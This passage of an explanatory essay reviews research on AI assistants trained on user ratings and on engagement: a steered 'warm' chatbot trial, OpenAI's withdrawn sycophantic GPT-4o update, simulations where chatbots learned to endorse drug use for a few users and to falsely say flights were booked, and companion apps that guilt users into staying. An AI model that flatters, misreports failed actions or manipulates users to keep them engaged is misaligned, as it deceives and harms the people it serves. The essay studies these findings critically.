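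The hostility that Milli's team found could also change, because Maya's assistant makes its own material, whereas Twitter's algorithm can only choose among posts that people have written. The assistant could leave out the insults, or it could flatter her political side more skilfully than any person has.

The collective trap would probably be weaker at first. Nobody else sees Maya's videos, so she wouldn't miss a joke or news by skipping them. Allcott and colleagues think AI-generated content may make people depend less on others being on the same platform. But if her friends all had their own videos, she might wish everyone watched less, yet keep watching because her friends still did.

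Even a limit Maya chose for herself might not get her back to the cello. If her assistant stopped making videos at ten, she could open YouTube. In the phone experiment, people spent about half of the time they saved on the six apps using other apps on the same phone.

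## What happens when AI systems are trained on users' approval?

An assistant can ask its user what she thinks of it. Many chatbots already do this crudely, by offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or by showing two answers and asking which is better, and the developer can use the results to train the next version. A rating is a stated preference, so an AI that learned from ratings would avoid the main problem with Maya's viewing history, which doesn't show whether she wants something or just can't resist it. But people usually rate an answer seconds after reading it, and they may no longer be glad of it a month later.

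The ideal experiment would train one assistant on ratings and another on something else, give each to thousands of people, and follow them for years. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a shorter experiment that covered half of this design. The researchers gave people a chatbot with a quality that earns good ratings at first, rather than one trained on ratings, and observed what happened as the novelty wore off.

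### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The quality was warmth, which Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking. At its warmest, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, confided in people and showed interest in them, while at its coldest it was formal and impersonal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

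A language model turns a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and works out its reply from them layer by layer. The researchers collected about 16,000 training examples that paired a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. They then searched for one list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the warm reply likelier when they added it to the activations at a certain layer, and the cold reply likelier when they subtracted it. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength:

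steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

Each participant used a chatbot with λ set at random to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 left the model's behaviour unchanged. In a separate test, 297 people found that the chatbot seemed steadily warmer as λ rose and made just as much sense.

Telling the chatbot to be warm or cold would have been easier than steering it, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. In simulated tests, requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends" shifted the style of instructed chatbots by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the steered chatbot's style by less than a quarter of a point.

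The researchers also decided at random whether people discussed their own emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

### What wore off and what grew

After each conversation, people rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. In the first session, the two warm settings scored 11 points higher than the two cold ones. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the warm chatbots slightly less engaging and the cold ones slightly more. They didn't find the warm ones more helpful at any stage.

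A developer who relied on first-session ratings would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot. But warm chatbots were still rated higher when the trial ended, so ratings from the fourth week would have favoured them too. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the cold chatbots would have caught up about eleven sessions later.

Sadness at parting showed the opposite pattern. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Their sadness was 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones, and it rose by about 2 points a week on average, slightly faster the warmer the chatbot was. Kirk and colleagues treat this sadness as a sign of wanting, and ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was as a sign of liking. On those measures, people who used warm chatbots wanted them more while liking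 them less, much as Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction.

Ordinary friendships can look similar, since the excitement of meeting someone fades while we come to miss them more. Kirk and colleagues reply that a deepening friendship should also bring benefits, such as feeling understood. In their trial, the feeling of being understood declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm chatbots.

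They also sorted participants by how their own liking and sadness changed over the four weeks.

| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and felt sadder at parting | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and felt less sad | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without feeling sadder | 13.8% |
| Liked it less but felt sadder | 23.0% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the last row as a sign that dependency is forming. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person ended up in that row. Since the overall share was 23 per cent, that means roughly 25 in every 100 users of warm chatbots and 21 in every 100 users of cold ones. Using a warm chatbot to discuss emotional topics, rather than a cold one to discuss politics, produced one extra case for every 11 people.

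These figures are less alarming than they may sound. Most of the people in the last row would probably have been there with a cold chatbot too. The group is also smaller than chance would produce. Sadness rose for 68 per cent of participants and liking fell for 41 per cent, so if the two were unrelated, 28 per cent would have shown both. The real figure is lower because most people's liking and sadness rose or fell together.

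Sadness is also an uncertain measure of wanting. People can be sad at the end of a holiday without craving another one, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. A better measure would be how often they came back unprompted, but the researchers were paying them to turn up every weekday.

The one test of behaviour came at the end, when participants could either finish at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. However, the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. Some people may also have said goodbye out of politeness, and the share who did so didn't clearly differ overall between the warm and cold settings.

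After four weeks, people who had used the chatbot's warm settings were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future than those who had used the cold ones, by about 6 points out of 100. This is the best evidence that the chatbot changed what people wanted. A single conversation had no clear effect a month later. The four-week shift was modest, and people were reporting intentions rather than behaviour, but the researchers had assigned the settings at random, so the difference in warmth must have caused it. An AI that later offered these people more companionship would be serving a wish that another AI had strengthened.

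Talking to a warm chatbot had no measurable health benefit over talking to a cold one. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to the warm chatbot, but the difference shrank with time. After a month, the two groups were about equal in emotional health (mood, anxiety and wellbeing) and social health (loneliness and contact with others). The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large average effect in either direction, but not a large effect on a few people.

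People who had spent the month discussing their emotional lives had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session study suggests that discussing politics helped people slightly and discussing their feelings had no effect, but again the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

People liked the warmest setting less than the one below it, so an AI tuned to please them would probably stop short of the greatest possible warmth. This would not protect them from attachment, because attachment and the desire for more AI companionship also peaked at a warmth of around 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot when set to 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer each year.

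None of this amounts to addiction in the sense used here. The trial didn't measure compulsive use or whether people wished they could stop, and 93 per cent said they had enjoyed taking part. The trial also can't separate warmth from flattery. The model's score on a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, rose from 37 per cent at a λ of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5.

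### How ratings can produce flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened.

In one stage of training, a model writes answers to many requests. Several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developer decides how much each signal counts. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

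An invented example shows why the weighting matters. Maya asks whether it was wrong to cancel dinner with her sister for the third time to watch videos. A candid answer gets 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings. A flattering answer, which tells her she was right to put herself first, gets 6 and 9. If ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5. Training can therefore favour flattery even if nobody at the company wants the model to flatter anyone.

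OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured flattery. The company then tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response and released it. OpenAI withdrew the model within days, even though both what users said and what they did had appeared to favour it.

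A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Kirk and colleagues' results make this plausible, because their participants' first ratings poorly predicted how they felt a month later. But feedback also helped correct the mistake, since OpenAI was watching users' reactions over the weekend when it decided the update had gone wrong. Ratings from more people over a longer time may be much better than ratings from a short test.

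### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The year before, researchers had produced much worse behaviour in simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by another language model. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users and was then trained to give more of the kinds of reply they had liked and fewer of the kinds they had disliked. The chatbot had already had ordinary safety training and was mostly harmless at the start.

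Some simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to take drugs and rated it highly if it approved, so it learned to encourage them. Others asked a chatbot for help booking a flight, but the booking tool failed. These users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the flight was booked.

A third group of simulated users wasn't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Similarly, Maya didn't want the headband until she had worn it. Williams and colleagues admit that this part of their simulation was unrealistic.

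In the therapy conversations, the chatbot still learned to give harmful advice when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it. It identified those users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. OpenAI's statement about the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, 2 per cent of whom would be 10 million people. A developer who checked a few hundred ordinary conversations might see nothing wrong.

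The obvious remedies often failed. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. They also used another model to remove bad conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This helped in some cases, but the booking chatbot switched from lying to talking people out of their trips. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language.

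The researchers chose what their simulated users would reward, so the results can't show how many real people reward harmful advice. But they show that if a few people reward such advice, a model may learn to identify them during training. The models were also very small by today's standards. A more capable model might manipulate people more skilfully, though its developer would probably have better ways of checking it.

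### Why people approve of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what real people reward. They first measured how common flattery is. Eleven leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all these people to be in the wrong, but the models took their side 51 per cent of the time on average.

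In one later experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The chatbot approved of what half of them had done. Compared with the rest, these people became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

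Participants often described the approving chatbots as objective or fair, so they apparently didn't recognise the flattery when they gave these ratings. If people can't tell that an answer is flattery, asking them to rate it more carefully may not help much.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much harm flattery does, because it compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot in between. Nobody checked who was right in these real quarrels, so some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. Each person had only one conversation, so the results can't show whether people tire of flattery as Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of warmth.

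An assistant that had learned to flatter Maya could keep her watching without improving its videos. Whenever she felt guilty about the cello, it could tell her she deserved a quiet evening, and she might give that answer a thumbs-up. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice's assistant similarly keeps her satisfied by soothing her worries about her diet.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Warmth and reassurance can also do people good, and someone who lives alone may need them more than most. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change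 of season could explain both results.

Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were already getting lonelier may have talked to ChatGPT more.

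Heavy use was also rare. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the five the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged 28. If most people felt a strong pull to use ChatGPT, more of them would have continued past five minutes.

The researchers did assign people at random to type or speak, and the speakers to hear a neutral or an expressive voice. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, while those who typed did so for 4.4 minutes. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent. This is some evidence that a product can be more engaging without being more addictive. But this comparison leaves out part of the voice's effect, because the voice also made conversations longer, and longer use was associated with worse results.

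There is also evidence that AI companions benefit the people who talk to them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research, led by De Freitas, which found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness because people felt heard. Kirk and colleagues found no lasting gain, but both results could be true if each conversation brings some relief that soon fades. A companion that brings only brief relief might still be worth having, provided it doesn't make its user less likely to see friends.

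### When users say goodbye

People often end a conversation with a companion app by saying goodbye, which signals that they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps responded to these goodbyes. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times with each app, and two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

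Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, and some described the companion physically holding the user back. The figure was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 per cent for Talkie, 31 per cent for Replika, about 27 per cent for Character.ai and about 14 per cent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a mental wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, which has a public purpose as well as a duty to its investors.

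To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
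| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered it | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| There is one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The most effective reply kept people in the conversation about six times as long as a polite goodbye. The researchers found that people stayed out of curiosity about the "one more thing" it mentioned, or out of anger at some of the other replies, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations they read, people repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. An AI trained on time spent would still be rewarded for keeping them there.

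An extra minute and a half is not an addiction, and participants talked to this companion only once. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. A company that cared only about money might therefore let users leave politely, as long as it tracked how many remained after a year as well as daily usage.

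### The training signal and the business

There is mixed evidence that companion apps respond to goodbyes as they do because of how they earn money, which is through subscriptions, add-ons and advertisements. Flourish gives this explanation some support, because its replies show that a companion app doesn't have to pressure users to stay, but it differs from the other apps in purpose as well as finances. Among the other five, Chai carries advertisements and had the lowest rate of replies that pressured users to stay, while Replika carried none and had more than twice that rate.

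We also can't tell from commercial pressure how the clinging got into the replies. A company might have instructed its companions to keep people talking, or trained them on conversation length. Several of the apps also offer many different characters, and some of these may cling because needy lovers in fiction talk that way. De Freitas and colleagues observed only the replies, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

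The evidence about training on approval is clearer. Some of Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots learned to manipulate people even though they had nothing to sell. OpenAI had the same business before and after the GPT-4o update, so a change in its business can't explain why the model suddenly became more flattering. A commercial motive can still affect which signals a company chooses to train on. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce flattery when users prefer it and come back for more.

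The two problems need different remedies. If Maya paid a fixed price for an assistant with no advertisements, the company selling it would have less reason to make it plead with her at bedtime. But the assistant might flatter her just as much if the company trained it on her ratings.

Even an AI companion with neither fault might not free people who are already attached to one. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk once a week to a plain chatbot the researchers had set up. At first they saw it differently from their own companions. From the third week, their views of the two began to converge, and those who thought most highly of their own companions tended to think more highly of the new chatbot too.

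All of these people already had a companion, so the results may not apply to someone who has never wanted one. They had also agreed to keep coming back, and the researchers asked for their impressions after every conversation, which may have encouraged them to see the chatbot as a companion. Still, much of what they felt seems to have come from their own habits and expectations. If Maya grew fond of an assistant that begged her not to go, then switched to one that wished her good night, she might be just as attached to the new one within a month.

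## Can an AI be built to serve reflective wishes?

Those chatbots learned to flatter from ratings that people mostly gave within moments of seeing an answer. To serve Maya's reflective wishes, an assistant would have to find out what she thinks of her evenings when she considers them calmly. Researchers have made some progress on finding this out, but they know much less about what the assistant should do when she asks for something else at nine o'clock.

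### Reflection by guided conversation

People often have no preference about an unfamiliar question at first and form one as they think about it. Blair, Larson and Law therefore built a system that interviews people before it tries to predict their judgements (*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025).

The system sorts many examples of behaviour into groups and shows the person one typical example from each. The person says whether the behaviour is acceptable and why. A language model then guesses which features they are going by and suggests others they may have overlooked. They reply, and can go back and change their earlier answers. Finally, the system asks about the example it finds hardest to classify, which it identifies with a simple formula:

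uncertainty = 1 − |p(acceptable) − p(unacceptable)|

An example that the model rates 95 per cent likely to be acceptable has an uncertainty of 0.1. One that it rates 55 per cent likely has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about it. From then on, the model rereads the whole conversation whenever it judges something new.

With Maya, the examples could be evenings from the past month. She might say that Tuesday was a waste and Friday was lovely, though she watched six videos on both. The assistant might guess that she minds the videos only when she has work the next day, and ask whether it also matters that her sister was there on Friday.

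Blair and colleagues tested the system on 21 people at the University of Waterloo, who watched a simulated character gather apples among other characters' orchards and judged whether it was behaving respectfully. The system predicted their later judgements with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version that collected explanations but skipped the reflective conversation scored 59 per cent. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The full system scored 65 per cent, and the version without the conversation scored 53.

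The conversation helped, and took less than 20 minutes on average. But in the car study, a small conventional model trained on 30 of each person's answers reached 79 per cent. Conversation seems most useful when people disagree a lot and the system has few examples from each person, which is probably the situation of a new personal assistant.

Participants gave the judgements used as the test straight after the conversation, so the studies can't show whether they would have stood by them a week later. Some people also changed their idea of respect because of features the system suggested. Reflection is supposed to do that, but an assistant that can change someone's mind about respect by mentioning a feature could also change Maya's mind about the cello. Nobody in the study was tempted by the apples, so it didn't test what happens when people are tempted by something.

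### Two choices or a written instruction

An assistant could watch what Maya does instead of interviewing her. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that an AI predicted people's choices slightly better from their earlier choices than from their written instructions. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed prize and a four-in-five chance of a bigger one. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar lotteries. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a person's choices and another saw only their instructions, and each predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs.

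| What the AI knew | Correct predictions | Out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | 8.5 |
| The person's written instructions | 71% | 9.2 |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% | 9.6 |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they were informative. Two easy choices, where nearly everybody picks the same lottery, raised accuracy only to 68 per cent.

People struggled most with putting their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing each person's choices, they averaged 1,546 characters and predicted about as well as the choices did. This is a reason to interview people instead of giving them an empty text box.

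Ellis and Huang's result is a weaker reason to trust behaviour where temptation is involved. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person went on to choose. That is reasonable for lotteries, which people chose between twice in one sitting, presumably in much the same mood. Applying the same test to Maya would presuppose that she wants whatever she chooses. After two evenings, an assistant could predict her nine o'clock request almost perfectly, whereas her January instruction about the cello would predict it badly, so the instruction would count as the worse guide to what she wants. Ellis and Huang leave cases like hers to future research, and acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their statements and choices differ.

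They also looked at what an AI does when it has both kinds of information and the two point to different lotteries. Claude followed the written instructions in 67 per cent of these conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49 per cent. Two assistants that knew the same things about Maya might therefore give her quite different evenings, perhaps without either developer intending it.

### Ratings that arrive late

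A developer could keep using ratings but collect them later. Maya might rate each of ten videos 8 out of 10 as it ends, but on Sunday give the whole evening 3. Late ratings would have reduced the mistake in Kirk's trial, where the warm chatbots lost most of their early lead within a month.

Late ratings, however, contain much less information. Someone who watches ten videos a night can give 70 immediate ratings a week but only seven ratings of whole evenings, and a low rating for Tuesday doesn't show what went wrong. Perhaps all ten videos were good, but the user should have stopped after five.

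Waiting also gives the assistant time to influence the answer. An assistant trained on Sunday's ratings would be rewarded for anything that made Maya content by Sunday, including persuading her that she had never cared much about the cello. Carroll and colleagues found this kind of manufactured consent when an AI goes by people's final standards. As a safeguard, Maya could write down in advance what a good month would look like, and a month would count as good only if it also met that description. She would need a way to revise the description, or she would be stuck with January's ambitions permanently.

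### Values with reasons attached

Choices, ratings and one-line instructions leave out why a person wants something. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that this is why AI systems confuse addiction with genuine preference. Written principles such as "be helpful" are also incomplete, because they don't settle what counts as help in a hard case. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which would record the reasons behind a value and how it fits with the person's other values, and set conditions for what can count as a value at all.

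One method, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, defines a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice and cares about for its own sake. A chatbot interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began by saying ChatGPT should quote the Bible against abortion. On reflection, they said they wanted answers that would put her in touch with trusted people who had more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. In a representative sample, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

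An assistant using this method would ask Maya what she notices when an evening has gone well. She might say she gets absorbed in something difficult, in which case a drawing class could suit her as well as the cello. Or she might say nobody needs anything from her for an hour. The first few videos would give her that, but the tenth probably wouldn't add to it.

What counts as a value is open to dispute. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love and community from tastes, fads and addictions, and they say this fixes only the form of people's values, not the content. A hedonist could reply that the form is already biased against pleasure. If an AI classes Maya's enjoyment of videos as a mere taste and her devotion to the cello as a value, it has discounted the videos before anyone has asked her. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical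 and that few systems use them.

### A limit set at noon

Suppose the assistant has learned all it can from conversations like these. At noon on Monday, Maya tells it to make no more than an hour of video a night. At ten that evening, she tells it to forget the limit. Many people in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues did much the same.

The assistant could obey, refuse, delay or ask.

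| What the assistant does | If she is craving a video | If she has a good reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | The limit fails when she needs it | She gets what she wants | The limit means nothing |
| Refuses | The limit works | It overrules her wrongly | She loses control, or opens another app |
| Delays | The craving may pass | She waits a little | She learns to cancel early |
| Asks | She may talk her way past it | She explains and gets the video | The question becomes nagging or pressure |

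Whether refusing is better than obeying depends on how often she has a good reason and how much each mistake matters. Suppose she cancels the limit on 20 nights a month, 15 times because of a craving she will regret and five times for a good reason, such as an unexpected day off tomorrow. Always obeying would be a mistake on 15 nights, and always refusing on five. If a wrongful refusal is more than three times as bad as an hour of regretted video, the assistant should obey. Many people would say it is, because having a machine overrule you about your own evening is worse than staying up too late. The assistant also has to guess how often her reasons are good and how bad each mistake is.

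A delay does less harm when the assistant is wrong, because Maya still gets the video on a night when she has a good reason to watch it. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, she gives in at night only because the video is immediate and the loss is not. If the assistant agrees but says the video will start in half an hour, both the video and the loss are in the future, as they were in January, and she would rather keep to her plan.

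This works only if half an hour is long enough to stop feeling like "now", which probably varies from person to person. A longer delay protects better against craving but also holds up more changes that people want for good reasons. Under British rules for online gambling, customers can lower their deposit limits at once, but an increase takes effect only after 24 hours and only if they confirm it. If Maya's limit worked this way, she could not relax it the same day, even for a good reason.

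Asking has an obvious weakness, because the person who answers is the one the limit was meant to restrain. Questions about facts may work better than questions about wishes. Maya can easily persuade herself that she deserves another hour, but less easily that she worked a double shift when she didn't. The wording would also matter a great deal, because "Shall I carry on?" and "Do you want to break your promise?" invite different answers. An assistant could steer the answer by choosing the question.

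It would be better to ask her at noon how to treat a cancellation at night. She might choose half an hour's delay on work nights and none at weekends. This still lets what she wants at noon override what she wants at night, which isn't always right, since at noon she isn't exhausted. But at noon she can remember both the evenings when she was tired and the ones she regretted. The rule should also lapse after a month unless she renews it, so that one strict choice doesn't bind her for the rest of the year.

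A much stronger pleasure would severely test any such arrangement. If someone asked for limits on their access to a stimulator and then demanded it back, as the woman with the electrode in her thalamus did, an assistant could refuse for longer than a family could. That would make the assistant more useful if the first request was the one the person would have endorsed on reflection, but more frightening if it wasn't.

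### The norms of a good assistant

Maya's preferences can't settle which of her preferences the assistant should follow. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They propose that an AI should meet standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant.

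They point out that developers already do something like this. Developers pay people to compare chatbot answers, and these people usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would personally enjoy. Developers therefore use these ratings to train the AI to meet a standard. A user's thumbs-up is different because the user may give it for any reason.

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sketch, a good assistant admits that it may be wrong about what a person wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them without pretending to know which is better. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over their immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It might also refuse to help the person harm others.

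The proposal is most helpful where a person's wishes have already changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences adapted to an addictive environment are no better informed than the old ones, so an AI can't use more information to decide which to serve. But a norm could still apply. We can blame a barman for deliberately getting a customer hooked even if the customer is now grateful for every drink. Similarly, a norm against cultivating cravings would forbid an assistant to give Maya the headband, even if she would come to love it.

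However, the norm has to distinguish cultivating a craving from introducing someone to a new pleasure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't draw that line and think society will have to. Norms also differ between roles, so a butler might bring a fifth whisky without comment, while a nurse would not. A companion sold to Maya to adore her, or a video service sold to entertain her, can meet the norms of its role and still take up all her evenings. So a lot depends on who defines the role, which at present is mostly the developer.

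### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 and used to train the company's Claude models, comes close to adopting reflective preferences. It says that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities, as Maya did in January. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion.

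Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and avoid moralising. The constitution doesn't specify which consideration should take priority when a person's immediate wishes conflict with their reflective ones. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and accepts that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate.

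OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI says it publishes the Model Spec partly so that people can understand and question how AI treats them. Since October 2025 it has discouraged behaviour that could add to people's isolation or their emotional reliance on the assistant. ChatGPT also shows reminders to take a break during long sessions.

OpenAI has said that it judges ChatGPT by whether people get done what they came to do and whether they come back, rather than by how long they spend on it. This is better than counting minutes, because it would give ChatGPT no credit for stretching an answer over twenty messages. But return visits are also a form of engagement. Maya comes back every evening and always gets the video she came for, so she would count as a success on both measures.

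There is little evidence on whether the companies keep these promises, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic uses sycophancy as one measure of how well Claude meets its aims. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, the company analysed a million conversations and found that about 6 per cent were requests for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of those requests, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The headline's claim that newer models halved the problem is encouraging, if true. But 25 per cent is a high rate for conversations in which Maya might ask whether she was wrong to cancel dinner with her sister again.

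Anthropic has also developed a scheme for rating how much a conversation might weaken someone's grip on reality or their own judgement, with attachment and dependency as aggravating factors. Neither measure shows whether people endorse their use of Claude on reflection. To find out, a company would have to ask them weeks later, preferably through outsiders. Kirk and colleagues estimated that models had been getting warmer each year, which suggests that the industry as a whole was not moving towards less attachment.

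### What the law requires

Governments have mostly regulated the design of these products. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft prohibited companies from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence. It also required them to let users leave when they asked and to remind them after two hours of continuous use to pause. The companion apps that De Freitas tested often made leaving difficult.

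California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is narrower and gives most of its protection to children. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that part.

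Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken another law, the Digital Services Act, through addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it.

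In the United States, much of the pressure has come from lawsuits that treat these services as defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's case against Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The company later agreed to settle, so there was no verdict. The Los Angeles case against Meta and Google was also about design. American law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, which is one reason plaintiffs focus on design. That protection may not extend to Maya's assistant, because it makes the videos itself.

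These laws would restrict an assistant that pressured Maya to stay or designed its videos to be hard to stop watching. They would do very little about one that made a good video whenever she asked. If she started watching at nine, a two-hour reminder rule would not interrupt her until eleven. California's rule would not do so until midnight, and only if she were a child.

### Who pays for restraint

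The law leaves most of this to companies, so it matters whether they can afford to act on reflective wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even developers with public-spirited missions face market pressure because they have to raise capital. Anthropic's constitution describes commercial success as central to the company's mission.

The pressure depends on how the company earns its money. Suppose Maya pays $30 a month and each video costs 20 cents to make. At five videos a night, the company breaks even. At ten, it loses $30 a month, so it would gain if she watched less. If advertisers paid 30 cents a video instead, each extra video would earn the company 10 cents, and it would want her to watch all night. Subscriptions therefore remove much of the reason to prolong her evenings. But the company still has a reason to make her feel that she can't do without the service, because it earns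 the most from subscribers who watch little and never cancel.

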